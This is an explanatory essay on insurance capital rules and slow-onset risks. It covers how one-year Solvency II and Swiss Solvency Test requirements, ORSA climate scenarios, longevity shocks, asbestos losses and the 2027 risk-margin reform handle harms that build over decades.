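# Annual capital requirements, scenario analysis and slow-onset catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI

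## What an annual capital requirement measures, and why slow-onset risks strain it

Capital requirements oblige banks and insurers to own more than they owe. The surplus, called capital, belongs to the shareholders, so they take losses first, and depositors or policyholders lose money only once it has run out. Financial regulators mostly base the minimum on what a firm could lose over the next twelve months. This period is the rule's horizon, and a one-year horizon suits storms, market crashes and loan defaults well enough.

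Other risks build over years or decades, so little of the harm appears in any single year. Climate change is the usual example. Rising life expectancy is another for insurers that have promised pensions. Asbestos was also a slow-onset risk, which insurers covered long before most of the claims arrived. Advanced artificial intelligence may be one too, if many smaller harms and dependencies add up to a catastrophe without one decisive event. A supervisor can keep the annual requirement and rely on it to reflect such risks, lengthen the horizon, or have firms analyse scenarios instead. The choice depends on what the annual figure measures.

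### The regulatory balance sheet

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. Munari, Weber and Wilhelmy (2021), in *Capital Requirements and Claims Recovery*, write its balance sheet as E = A − L, where A is the value of the assets, L the value of the liabilities and E the capital. The insurer knows these values today but is uncertain what they will be in a year. If E is below zero at the end of the year, the insurer owes more than it has.

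Most of L consists of technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for the claims it expects, plus a margin for the cost of holding capital against them. This margin makes an otherwise annual rule depend on the distant future. Under FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), a circular from the Swiss financial supervisor, an insurer estimates how much risk capital its existing contracts will require in each future year until it has paid the last claim, multiplies each amount by a cost-of-capital rate, discounts the results and adds them up. Swiss Re's *Methodology and valuation* describes the total as the amount needed to compensate a third party for the capital costs of winding down the portfolio after a severe loss. A consultation annex from EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, sets out a similar calculation for the European margin, with a projected capital requirement for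 each point in the lifetime of the obligations.

FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) covers 131 insurers. For the average Swiss life insurer, liabilities equalled 81% of assets, the capital requirement another 10%, and capital beyond the requirement about 10%. Across all 131 firms, available capital was 254% of the requirement. At the start of 2023, the margin was CHF 22.5 billion for the whole market, compared with CHF 75.5 billion of required capital on the definitions now in force.

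### The worst year in 200

Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, sets its capital requirement using value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm will not exceed over a given period with a given probability. Article 101 of the directive, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the probability at 99.5% and the period at one year. The requirement covers existing business and the new business expected over the next twelve months. For existing business, it covers only unexpected losses, because the technical provisions already include expected ones.

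Suppose an insurer simulates its next year 300,000 times and sorts the results from worst to best. The 99.5% value at risk (VaR) is about the loss in 1,500th place. An insurer with exactly that much capital would fail in about 1,500 of the simulated years, or one in 200. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, writes the requirement as P(E₁ < 0) ≤ 0.5%, where E₁ is capital at the end of the year, and quotes the directive's statement that ruin should occur "no more often than once in every 200 cases".

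The VaR does not depend on how severe the 1,500 failures are. It would be the same whether the insurer fell short of its obligations by one franc in each failure or by the full amount.

The Swiss Solvency Test uses the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, known as the expected shortfall. Kanton Luzern's rule *Risikotragendes Kapital* sets out a stricter 0.5% version, which averages the worst 1,500 of 300,000 simulated annual results. The national test would average the worst 3,000. FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) describes the national test to the public as surviving a once-in-a-century event. This is slightly loose, because a once-in-a-century loss is where the worst 1% begins, and the requirement is the average of the losses beyond it.

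If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures nearly agree. The European rule requires 2.58 standard deviations of capital and the Swiss rule 2.67. For a heavier-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 2, often used to model catastrophe losses, the Swiss figure is 41% higher. Anyone worried about rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer the Swiss measure, but Munari and colleagues prove that neither measure controls how much policyholders recover once an insurer has failed. They point out that getting back 80% of a claim is very different from getting back nothing, and an average over the tail allows either.

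The capital requirement covers one year partly because the insurer and its regulator can act when the year ends. An insurer whose capital has dropped below the requirement has to restore it, and FINMA can order it to cut its risks or transfer its contracts to another company. The margin in the technical provisions is there to pay the company that takes them on. Together, the annual test and the margin are meant to ensure that the insurer can live through one very bad year and still have enough left for another company to take over its obligations. This works only if new capital or a willing successor is available.

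### Thirty annual tests in a row

An insurer that sits exactly at the European minimum has a 0.5% chance of failing this year. Suppose it tops its capital back up every January, the chance never changes, and each year is independent of the last. Its chance of failing at some point in 30 years is then

1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14%. There is no error in the rule here. The directive limits failures per year, and a small annual chance adds up over a generation. Most insurers also hold well over the minimum, so 14% overstates the danger for a typical firm (if the models are right).

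A growing hazard is harder to deal with. For example, an insurer might face a single possible loss of 100 million, enough to ruin a firm that holds no capital against it. The probability of this loss is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every five years. The table shows the capital the insurer would need under each rule, assuming for now that it has no other risks.

| Year | Chance of the loss that year | Chance it has happened by then | Capital under 99.5% VaR | Capital under the average of the worst 1% |
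|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0 | 10 million |
| 6 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 0 | 20 million |
| 12 | 0.46% | 2.8% | 0 | 46 million |
| 13 | 0.53% | 3.4% | 100 million | 53 million |
| 20 | 1.39% | 9.6% | 100 million | 100 million |
| 30 | 5.57% | 35.0% | 100 million | 100 million |

For the first twelve years, the annual probability of the loss stays under 0.5%, so the insurer loses nothing in at least 99.5% of outcomes and the VaR is zero. In the thirteenth year the probability rises above 0.5%, and the capital requirement jumps to the full 100 million. Over 30 years the loss has a 35% chance of happening, and nearly three-quarters of that probability falls in the last decade.

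The Swiss measure does better because it registers the loss in the first year and rises with the probability. But it requires the same 10 million in year 1 whether the 0.1% hazard will double every five years or stay constant forever, because neither measure includes the growth rate. Changing the statistic therefore fixes the insensitivity to severity but not the problem of the one-year horizon.

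Real insurers have more than one risk, which makes the example somewhat less stark. The slow hazard uses up part of the 0.5% allowance, so the firm's ordinary losses must fit within 0.4% in year 1 and about 0.04% by year 12. If those losses are normally distributed and independent of the hazard, the hazard raises the requirement by about 3% in year 1 and about 30% by year 12. The requirement therefore rises somewhat before the jump, but this warning is weak for the first decade. It also depends on the model using the right probability, which is hard to estimate for a loss that nobody has yet seen.

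### Carney's horizon

*Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015) is the best-known account of why people with the power to act may not act in those early years. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board, told an audience at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that the catastrophic effects of climate change would fall beyond the horizons of most of those who could prevent them. These effects lie beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the mandates of central banks, which look two or three years ahead for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability. Future generations bear the cost, and the present one has no direct incentive to avoid it. Because the damage depends on cumulative emissions, acting early is cheaper, and by the time climate change is a defining issue for financial stability, "it may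 already be too late".

This claim is about incentives and mandates and doesn't depend on any property of VaR. An insurer could know every figure in the table above and still have no reason to spend money in year 1 on a loss that will probably fall on its managers' successors. But the two problems make each other worse. In the example, the capital rule's strongest warning comes in year 13, and if the harm comes from something that has been building up since year 1, the cheap remedies may no longer be available.

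### Revaluation, recalibration and repricing

It would be wrong to conclude that an annual test cannot register a slow risk at all. There are three ways it can.

For long contracts, revaluation lets an annual capital requirement reflect news about payments due decades later, provided the news arrives within the year. The year-end balance sheet includes the value of every payment the insurer still owes, so bad news about the far future becomes a loss in the year it arrives. Suppose an insurer owes 10 million a year for 30 years, a liability of about 224 million when discounted at 2%. If new evidence raises all the expected payments by 5%, the insurer pays only half a million more in the first year, but its liability rises at once by about 11 million.

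For this to work, the contracts must run long enough to reach the harm, and the evidence must arrive before the harm does. The insurer also needs a model of how far its own estimates could move within a year, as distinct from a model of next year's claims. The valuation must not understate distant payments either. A payment due in 30 years is valued at 55% of its face value at a discount rate of 2%, and at 31% at a rate of 4%. If a supervisor lets insurers choose an unduly high rate, much of a slow risk can disappear from their balance sheets. The IMF reported in November 2025 that the latest Swiss reform allows no such relief in either the discount rate or the margin. Revaluation also affects assets. Carney warned that investors might reassess companies dependent on fossil fuels all at once, in which case insurers would take the effect of decades of climate policy as a market loss in a single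 year.

Recalibration means updating the parameters of the capital rule as new evidence comes in. Solvency II builds its standard requirement from modules, one for each type of risk. Article 104, which Better Regulation reproduces, calibrates every module to a 99.5% confidence level over one year. If storms become more frequent, the storm parameters should rise, and the capital requirement should rise with them. Much of this work falls to supervisors because most insurers use a standard model. In 2024, FINMA counted 114 such insurers among its 131 firms.

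But recalibration needs data, and a hazard like the one in the table produces hardly any. There is a 97% chance that the loss does not occur in the first twelve years, which leaves a clean record just when the requirement should rise. Even averaging the true probabilities for those years would understate the risk, because the average is 0.24% and the probability in year 13 is 0.53%. The supervisor therefore needs a theory of the trend as well as a record of past losses, and has to be willing to act on the theory before losses confirm it. History is not encouraging here, since by Carney's account the insurance industry became more sophisticated about catastrophe risk after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost insurers $15.5 billion and bankrupted eight of them.

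Recalibration also cannot capture every risk. Article 101 covers quantifiable risks, and its definition of operational risk excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. A trend that will make a whole line of business unprofitable in fifteen years may never become a parameter.

Short contracts let insurers reprice as a hazard changes. An insurer that sells flood cover for twelve months does not need to know what the climate will be like in 2055, because each year it can raise the premium, tighten the terms or stop selling. As long as it keeps pace with the hazard, each year's policies are exposed to only a little of the long-term change. Carney thought general insurers were well placed to manage the physical risks of climate change in the near term, in good part because of short policies, but also because of forecasting models and a forward-looking capital regime. He noted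 that British insurers had come through 2011, one of the worst years on record for insurance losses, by holding capital for a one-in-200-year loss.

Repricing works only if premiums can move freely, customers can still afford them, and claims arrive while the premium is current. Asbestos claims arrived decades after insurers had sold the liability policies, too late to reprice them. Carney cited an estimate that asbestos would cost insurers $85 billion in the United States alone.

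Even where repricing protects the insurer, others are left bearing the risk. Carney reports that in parts of the Caribbean, storms left householders unable to buy private cover, after which mortgage lending dried up, property values collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. In Britain a publicly backed scheme, Flood Re, keeps insurance affordable for half a million homes at the highest risk of flooding. Some of the loss can also return to the insurer, because its asset managers may own buildings on a coast where its underwriters have prudently stopped offering cover. Every insurer in the market can pass the annual test while households, lenders and the state end up holding the risk. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the rule's purpose, since it has still protected policyholders under contracts already signed.

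### Scenarios and stress tests

All three routes depend on a probability, or on a price that reflects one, but scenario analysis does not. The analyst describes several futures, however distant, and works out the consequences of each, usually without saying how likely any of them is. For the hazard in the table, the analyst could describe a year 30 in which the loss has happened and work back to what the insurer could have done about it in year 5, without knowing that the probability started at 0.1%.

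A stress test is narrower. A firm or supervisor uses it to measure whether the firm, or the whole system, can withstand a specified severe scenario, usually against a pass mark. In FINMA's survey, Swiss life insurers calculate how a worldwide depression, a pandemic, a fall in Swiss property prices and other prescribed events would affect their balance sheets, and FINMA reports the share of capital that would remain after each one. It compares these results with a reference loss, the largest an insurer could bear and still meet the solvency requirement. For the life insurers together, which have CHF 57.5 billion of capital against a requirement of CHF 25.8 billion, the reference loss is CHF 31.7 billion.

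In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. FINMA's reference loss would be a natural starting point. The analyst would then search for a chain of events that could cost CHF 31.7 billion. This is the hard part, but it can reveal dangers that no one would have thought to include in an ordinary scenario.

These methods offer no obvious way to turn their results into an amount of capital. A loss of 100 million in year 30 of one scenario might justify holding 100 million today, nothing, or something in between, and the right amount can't be determined without a probability. The results also depend heavily on who chose the scenarios. A supervisor who leaves out the event that eventually ruins the firm will get a very precise but falsely reassuring answer.

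Carney still recommended stress tests for climate change, as a technique well suited to "tail risks likely to grow fatter with time", and wanted companies to disclose their emissions and plans to inform those tests. Some people had suggested adjusting capital rules to speed up investment in a low-carbon economy, but he called the idea flawed because the rules exist to protect financial stability and past attempts to use them for other ends had shown the danger. His objection leaves open whether a capital rule should look further ahead to protect solvency itself. European regulators later kept the one-year test and added scenarios, and the Bank of England has given its own reasons for keeping one-year horizons.

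## Solvency II and climate change: keeping the one-year test and adding scenarios

In August 2018 the European Commission asked the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) how well Solvency II dealt with sustainability, particularly climate change. EIOPA replied with its *Opinion on Sustainability within Solvency II* (2019), which has set the direction of European rules since. It acknowledged that a one-year capital requirement cannot fully capture the medium- and long-term effects of climate change, but recommended keeping the one-year horizon. Insurers were to study the longer-term effects through scenarios in their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), which can look decades ahead but does not set the capital requirement. Every insurer carries out this review of its risks and capital needs at least once a year.

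### Why EIOPA kept one year

EIOPA gathered evidence from 153 individual insurers and 31 groups. Its draft, *Consultation Paper on an opinion on sustainability within Solvency II* (2019), summarised their three arguments against putting climate change into the capital requirement: one year was too short for the effects to appear, property insurers could reprice when each year's cover ran out, and some insurers expected to have 10 to 20 years to adjust their investments.

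Decent evidence supports the repricing argument. After the windstorm Kyrill in 2007, insurers had paid on average 93% of the eventual claims within twelve months, so they knew roughly what the storm had cost them by the time they renewed their policies. But repricing policies doesn't protect an insurer's investments. EIOPA cites a 2018 survey by the French supervisor in which 93% of the insurers selling natural-catastrophe cover took physical climate risks into account, while only 30% of all 138 insurers analysed those risks in their assets. EIOPA disagreed that there was plenty of time to adjust, because markets could revalue carbon-intensive assets suddenly.

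EIOPA also required any change to a capital requirement to rest on "a proven risk differential compared to the status quo". This protects the rule from political fashions, and it is close to Carney's objection to using capital rules for other ends. The standard is hard to meet for slow-onset risks, because the proof tends to come only when the losses do. In the same opinion, EIOPA noted that the existing requirements were based on historical events and that past data alone would probably predict future risks badly. It therefore recommended that insurers do the forward-looking work in the ORSA, where they can use estimates without first having to prove them.

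### The case against a longer horizon

Almost every respondent to EIOPA's draft who expressed a view agreed that the horizon should stay at one year (EIOPA, 2019). Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argued that a longer horizon would probably leave the industry with too much capital and make the requirement more uncertain, because climate change is hard to predict. It added that the existing test covers severe events, including those climate change causes, since insurers must withstand a one-in-200-year shock.

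The Actuarial Association of Europe argued that a longer horizon would require a complete redesign of Solvency II. It said that reliable forward-looking data did not exist and that insurers could often change their premiums, terms and hedges along the way. It added that a rule counting losses over many years would also have to count the profits insurers earn in those years, which would absorb some of the losses.

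A simple example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose an insurer makes an average profit of 50 million a year, with a standard deviation of 100 million, and its results are normally distributed and independent from year to year. Ignoring the profit, it needs 258 million of capital to meet a 99.5% test over one year and 815 million to meet the same test over ten. If it can count ten years of expected profit, the second figure falls to 315 million. But a 99.5% test over ten years allows one failure in 200 decades, which is far stricter than one in 200 years. An annual test at 99.5% allows a failure rate of about 5% per decade, and at that level the ten-year requirement is only about 20 million. (All the ten-year figures look only at the balance when the decade ends, so they miss an insurer that would have failed in year 4.)

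So a longer horizon would not necessarily require too much capital. Insurers could need three times as much as now or hardly any, depending on decisions that have little to do with climate change. The actuaries' point about redesign seems stronger than the industry's point about over-capitalisation.

Insurance Europe claims that the one-in-200-year test already covers climate-related disasters, but this is true only if the test's parameters describe today's climate. The actuaries were more careful, accepting that climate change was already affecting severe weather but seeing too little evidence that it materially changed the worst-case loss within one year. They wanted supervisors to recalibrate the test if that evidence emerged.

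Some respondents disagreed. One wanted a longer horizon. Another, Global Warning, thought physical climate risk should not be assessed company by company, because the risk is systemic and states and taxpayers would end up sharing most of it. Finance Watch, a campaign group, agreed that a change was not necessarily needed yet, but thought that accelerating climate change and biodiversity loss might justify a review later. The environmental law charity ClientEarth observed that insurers could remain solvent while no longer offering cover that society needs, which no horizon for the capital requirement would prevent.

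### What the ORSA scenarios involve

EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) turned the recommendation into more detailed guidance for national supervisors. An insurer first identifies which climate risks are material, meaning that ignoring them could change a decision by its board. It considers physical risks, such as floods and rising seas, and transition risks, such as a carbon tax that reduces the value of its investments. If it concludes that climate change is immaterial, it has to explain why. Current reinsurance is not a sufficient reason, because reinsurers may offer less cover as the hazard grows. Location can also mislead, because a town with no flood risk today may have one after the sea has risen.

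An insurer with material risks then analyses at least two long-term scenarios. In one, global warming stays below 2°C, and preferably within 1.5°C. In the other, it exceeds 2°C. A single scenario could make a vulnerable insurer look safe. Rapid decarbonisation could hurt an insurer that owns shares in oil companies, while a failure to decarbonise would hurt one that covers coastal property.

EIOPA suggested treating the next 5 to 10 years as the short term, the next 30 as the medium term and the next 80 as the long term. Insurers usually look three to five years ahead in an ORSA. EIOPA did not expect the same precision over 80 years, and it allowed insurers to update the long-term analysis less than once a year if no new material exposures had appeared. It also let insurers new to the analysis start with a largely qualitative exercise.

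These concessions are sensible. A projection of an insurer's balance sheet in 2100 has to include business it has not yet written, at prices nobody knows, so a precise answer would be spurious. The scenarios are useful for testing whether the insurer's strategy would still work in each of them. However, a board can easily ignore a result that is too rough to support a capital requirement.

At first, few insurers considered climate scenarios. National supervisors reviewed the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three-quarters of those under Solvency II, and found references to climate scenarios in at most 13%. The true share may have been lower, because in many countries the count included insurers that had mentioned climate change without analysing a scenario. Of the analyses supervisors found, 58% were purely qualitative, and most of the quantitative ones covered one to five years or gave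 no period.

Some of the scenarios were hard to distinguish from ordinary catastrophe planning. One insurer increased its expected losses by 5% a year in the lines of business affected by climate change. Another imagined four European windstorms in one year, with no reinsurance left for the fourth, and added a reinsurer's default and a financial crisis until the insurer failed. A few scenarios did start from climate projections. One insurer used a high-emissions pathway from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and raised its estimated losses by 38% for floods and 82% for coastal submersion.

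### The 2025 monitoring exercise

EIOPA reviewed insurers' practices again in 2024 and published the results in July 2025. According to its *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025), most insurers in the sample now include climate scenarios and consider both physical and transition risks. Many quantify the effects, and in a growing number of cases they link the results to specific management actions. EIOPA presented the exercise as a sign of important progress.

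There has probably been real progress, but the figures don't show how much. The sample covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of insurers by number, so it consisted largely of big firms. EIOPA reports that "most" of them use scenarios, without giving a percentage. More than half of 26% is more than 13% of all insurers, so the finding establishes only that the share of firms has passed the old upper limit of 13%. The true share could well be much higher, since some small insurers outside the sample presumably use scenarios too, but EIOPA accepts that it may need further work to find out what they do.

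EIOPA found that countries whose insurers have comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risks were material, and it did not think that differences in risk could fully explain this. Insurers may be using different thresholds or methods, or some may be making less effort. Only insurers with material climate risks have to analyse the long-term scenarios, so an insurer that sets a high threshold for materiality can avoid the analysis altogether.

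The second is the time horizon. EIOPA moved long-term climate risk from the capital requirement to the ORSA because one year was too short, but many insurers still struggle to look beyond their usual three to five years. They lack data, their models are uncertain, and long-term results do not fit their business planning period. As a result, climate risks still have limited influence on strategy and capital planning in some parts of the market.

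Stress tests were the other tool EIOPA proposed in 2019. Its 2018 test of European insurers had included a natural-catastrophe scenario, but the 2021 and 2024 tests addressed more immediate worries than climate change. The 2021 test was about a prolonged pandemic with low interest rates, and the 2024 test was about geopolitical tensions, supply chains and inflation.

### Putting the future into the annual charge

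The alternative to adding scenarios is to recalibrate the annual requirement to account for future conditions. In its 2019 opinion, EIOPA recommended recalibrating Solvency II's charge for natural catastrophes every three to five years using the latest data and science, including the potential effects of climate change. It also wanted to investigate whether the charge should better cover drought and wildfire.

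How much this achieves depends mainly on the data. Suppose the frequency of damaging storms rises by 2% a year and a supervisor estimates it from the average of the last 30 years. The estimate will be about 75% of the true frequency for the coming year, and will fall to about 68% if the supervisor waits five years before recalibrating. Recalibrating every three years would keep it at 70% or above, which is only a small improvement because most of the error comes from using an average of the past. If the supervisor instead estimated the trend correctly and set the parameter for the middle of the next five years, the error would never exceed about 5%.

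This is still a one-year test, which may be enough for an insurer that can reprice its policies every year.

Supervisors have taken some steps in this direction. Basu and Baldi of the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a United Nations network of insurance supervisors, surveyed its members in mid-2024. *Integration of Climate-related Risks in Insurance Regulatory Capital Frameworks* reports that 58% of the 31 respondents reflected climate change in their capital requirements for natural catastrophes. It also describes a 2021 paper in which EIOPA supported a formal process for reassessing the European catastrophe charge and recalibrating it where climate change made a material difference.

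The survey probably overstates how many supervisors have changed a parameter to account for climate change. The same percentage, 58%, said they had incorporated climate risks in their capital rules in general, but respondents disagreed on what this meant. Some answered yes because they believed that market prices and standard valuation methods already included every relevant risk, including climate change. Others used similar methods but answered no, because they counted only a calibration backed by evidence. One supervisor acknowledged that its catastrophe charge had never been updated for climate change.

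With a supervisor's approval, insurers can also calculate their capital requirement using their own models. At the end of 2023, 31 groups and 148 individual insurers did so, and together they accounted for more than half of European premiums. Solvency II does not prevent these models from including climate trends before the standard parameters do, but in 2019 EIOPA did not receive enough information to judge whether the models did so.

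### Extra capital for fossil-fuel assets

The catastrophe charge concerns the policies an insurer sells. The equivalent question for its investments is whether it should hold more capital against shares and bonds that depend on fossil fuels, because climate policy or new technology could sharply reduce their value.

In 2019 the evidence did not meet EIOPA's standard of proof. EIOPA found no meaningful difference in risk between sustainable listed shares and other listed shares, and thought a firm conclusion would need data from more than one economic cycle. It wanted more detailed data on bonds and property, and had no usable evidence on unlisted shares and unrated debt. But if the sharp fall in fossil-fuel assets is still to come, past prices will show little about it, even if they are detailed and cover several economic cycles. A supervisor who wants to set a capital charge for the risk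 has to estimate it from scenarios of the transition.

EIOPA later changed its position. Basu and Baldi record that it has recommended additional capital requirements for fossil-fuel assets. This is unusual among supervisors, since 84% of their respondents had left transition risk out of their capital rules. Some were considering adding it, and others did not see it as a priority.

Hausruckinger and Hanika (2026) report in *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* that lawmakers reforming Solvency II adopted neither a "brown penalising factor", which would raise the capital requirement for polluting assets, nor a "green supporting factor", which would lower it for clean ones. Insurers had opposed both. Insurance Europe argued that assets must be treated differently only where their risks demonstrably differ, and that anything else would distort investment.

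This is a good argument against the green factor, which would let insurers hold less capital without evidence that they had less to lose. It is weaker against a charge for fossil-fuel assets. If the charge proves unnecessary, insurers will have held somewhat too much capital against part of their portfolios. If it was needed but never imposed, they will have too little capital just as many of them lose money on the same assets. However, a charge derived from transition scenarios would depend on the probabilities of those scenarios, which nobody can estimate reliably.

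### What Directive (EU) 2025/2 changes

The reform is Directive (EU) 2025/2, which the EU adopted in November 2024 and published in January 2025. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to write it into national law. On climate change, it largely confirms EIOPA's 2019 choice. It keeps the annual test and does not immediately change the capital formula, but it makes long-term scenario analysis a legal duty.

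A new Article 45a requires insurers with material exposure to climate risks to analyse at least two long-term scenarios in their ORSA. Warming stays below 2°C in one, as before, and must now "significantly" exceed 2°C in the other. This change is useful because a 2.1°C scenario would have satisfied the wording of the 2021 opinion, but an insurer would have learned very little from it. According to Hausruckinger and Hanika, the analysis has to cover the short, medium and long term and go beyond the usual three to five years. The directive also requires insurers to consider pandemics, inflation and other large-scale developments in the ORSA, and gives small, simple insurers lighter obligations.

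The directive requires EIOPA to keep reviewing the capital charge for catastrophes and to assess whether assets with sustainability risks need separate capital treatment. Both ways of reflecting climate change in the annual charge therefore remain open.

Lawmakers can put a forward-looking judgement into a capital charge when they want to, as they did for interest rates elsewhere in the same directive. Rates in Europe fell for years, eventually below zero, and the old formula worked badly. The parameters must now reflect the risk that rates "may further decrease even where they are low or negative". They must therefore allow for more than the historical record shows, although lawmakers added this requirement only after the damage was obvious.

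The directive also reduces the margin in insurers' technical provisions, which depends on capital needs decades ahead, by introducing a new calculation method and lowering the cost-of-capital rate. Hausruckinger and Hanika explain that the EU wanted to release capital to support the recovery from COVID-19. Lawmakers may have had good reasons to think the old margin was too large, but the reform requires insurers to consider the distant future more carefully while reducing the amount they must set aside for it.

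### Whether the scenarios change anything

All this depends on insurers acting on what they learn. Hausruckinger and Hanika support using the ORSA for emerging risks but warn that some insurers may treat it as a compliance exercise. They cite a 2017 assessment in which EIOPA found that insurers were not using ORSA results adequately in their decisions. They also cite a 2015 survey by the Casualty Actuarial Society, in which regulatory compliance was the motive insurers named most often for conducting an ORSA. The ORSA had little or no effect on how 77% of the companies assessed their capital adequacy and on how 84% allocated capital internally.

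This evidence is old. The 2015 survey predates Solvency II, which took effect in 2016, and EIOPA's assessment came only a year after that. A 2016 survey of 80 Spanish insurers was more encouraging. In it, 72% saw great value in the ORSA for risk culture and decisions, though they were assessing their own work. Hausruckinger and Hanika also point to the improvement EIOPA found in 2024 as a sign that detailed guidance works. The guidance does seem to have led more insurers to run scenarios, but that doesn't show whether they hold different assets, sell different policies or keep more capital as a result. EIOPA's own findings on capital planning are still lukewarm.

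The industry's case for leaving capital requirements unchanged therefore depends on how effective the ORSA is. Insurance Europe and others argued that scenarios would capture the long-term risks that the capital requirement misses. AMICE (2021), which represents mutual insurers, stressed that climate change is gradual and that insurers can adapt. Both may be right about an insurer that responds to its 30-year scenario by no longer buying coastal property. But if the insurer files the report and changes nothing, its capital and exposures are the same as they would have been without the scenario.

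Supervisors can connect scenario analysis to capital requirements by imposing a capital add-on, an extra requirement for a single insurer whose standard requirement does not adequately reflect its risks or whose governance is deficient. In 2023 the German supervisor imposed one on the life insurer Signal Iduna because of weaknesses in its cyber and IT security. A supervisor could presumably treat a careless climate analysis as a governance failure in the same way. An add-on for a well-analysed loss 30 years away would be harder to justify, because the requirement it supplements covers only the next twelve months.

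## Longer lives and asbestos: two slow insurance liabilities

An annuity pays an income for life in return for a lump sum, and the insurer loses money on it if customers live longer than expected. Insurers lost money on asbestos, a mineral that causes fatal disease, because companies they had covered decades earlier had exposed people to it. Solvency II's one-year test reflects longer lives reasonably well, but most of the asbestos losses did not appear in the annual accounts of Lloyd's of London until it was too late to do much about them.

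### A 20% fall in mortality overnight

Under Solvency II's standard formula, an insurer calculates what its annuities would cost if every mortality rate fell immediately and permanently by 20%. The resulting increase in its liabilities is its capital charge for longevity. The sudden fall stands in for a gradual discovery that people will live longer over the coming decades than the insurer assumed.

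For example, an insurer might owe a 70-year-old man 10,000 at the end of each year for life. His mortality rate is assumed to be 1.5% this year and to rise by 10% a year as he ages, after allowing for expected medical and social progress. At a discount rate of 2%, the insurer needs about 140,000 today to cover the payments. If it assumes mortality rates 20% lower at every age, it needs about 151,900, so the capital charge is 11,900, or 8.5% of the annuity's value. The lower mortality adds only 30 to the expected payments in the first year. Almost all of the charge comes from revaluation, one of the three ways a slow risk can enter an annual test.

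The charge depends heavily on when the payments fall. If the same man's pension started ten years later, the shock would add 17% to its value, because a larger share of the money would depend on him living to a great age. *Longevity trend risk over limited time horizons* (Richards, Currie and colleagues, 2020) used statistical models of mortality and similarly found that deferred annuities can require double the capital of annuities already in payment to people of the same age.

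An insurer can easily apply the 20% shock without its own mortality model. But the shock changes the level of mortality at once, while a real change in the trend has little effect in the first few years and a large effect after twenty.

### One more year of data

In 2014 Richards, Currie and Ritchie described a method that follows the one-year definition more literally. The insurer fits a forecasting model to past mortality and uses it to simulate the coming year's deaths. It adds the simulated year to the real data, fits the model again and revalues its annuities with the new forecast. It repeats this thousands of times and holds enough capital to cover the 99.5th percentile of the results. The method therefore measures how much one year of new data could change the insurer's mortality forecast for the next forty years.

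As a simplified example, suppose the insurer has 40 years of data, in which mortality improved by an average of 1.5% a year. Each year's change differs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2%, and the difference is permanent. In the worst year in 200, mortality ends up about 5% lower than forecast. The insurer then lowers all its future mortality rates by about 5% and, when it refits the model, raises its estimate of annual improvement from 1.5% to about 1.63%. Together, these changes add about 3,500 to the cost of the 70-year-old's annuity.

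In a full run-off calculation, the insurer follows the annuity until the last payment. It has to allow for random deviations in every later year and for the possibility that its original estimate of the trend was wrong. To be 99.5% sure of having enough for the man's whole lifetime, it needs about 9,800.

| Method | What the capital has to cover | Capital | Share of the annuity's value |
|---|---|---|---|
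| Standard formula | A permanent 20% fall in mortality | 11,900 | 8.5% |
| One-year refit | The worst year of new data in 200 | 3,500 | 2.5% |
| Full run-off | The worst lifetime in 200 | 9,800 | 7.0% |

The standard formula is the strictest of the three here, but only because the standard deviation is set at 2%. At 3%, the one-year figure rises to about 5,300 and the run-off figure rises to about 14,600, which is well above the standard charge. Richards and colleagues found that results varied considerably with the choice of model and less with the choice of statistic. A 99.5% value at risk required about as much capital as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the European and Swiss rules should require similar amounts of capital for this risk.

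Nearly all the difference between the one-year and run-off figures in the table comes from the confidence level, because the run-off figure applies the 99.5% standard to a whole lifetime instead of to each year. An insurer that held 3,500 and never added to it would have enough in about 82% of futures. An insurer with an independent 0.5% risk of failure every year for 40 years would also survive about 82% of the time. The table therefore doesn't show that one-year capital is far too low. In a master's thesis, Solognier (2020) found that one-year capital met the multi-year requirement for people who had already retired.

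A persistent trend also shows up gradually. If mortality improves by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, the insurer will eventually lose about 6,900 on this annuity. In the first year it pays out less than 2 extra, but it recognises a loss of about 700 when it refits the model. By the end of the sixth year it has recognised about half of the total loss, and more than 60% of the expected payments, by value, are still to come. None of these annual losses comes close to exhausting even the 3,500.

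The insurer can't raise the price of an annuity it has already sold, but it can raise the price of new ones, pay another company to take over some of the risk, and ask its shareholders for more capital while it still holds most of the money. Some of the losses it recognises will turn out to be false alarms, because one mild winter affects the figures in much the same way as the first year of a new trend. These false alarms are tolerable if the alternative is to wait for certainty.

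### The risk margin after 2027

The margin in an insurer's technical provisions, known as the risk margin, covers the cost of capital for later years. If SCRₜ is the capital requirement projected for t years from now and r is the discount rate, the formula has been

margin = 6% × Σ SCRₜ / (1 + r)^(t+1),

where 6% is the annual return that investors are supposed to require for supplying the capital. From 30 January 2027 it becomes

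margin = 4.75% × Σ λₜ × SCRₜ / (1 + r)^(t+1), with λₜ = max(0.96^t, 0.5).

The new rate reduces every year's contribution by about 21%. The factor λ reduces later contributions by another 4% for each year further into the future, until it reaches a floor of one half in year 17. Capital that an insurer will need in 20 years therefore adds about 40% as much to the margin as it did before.

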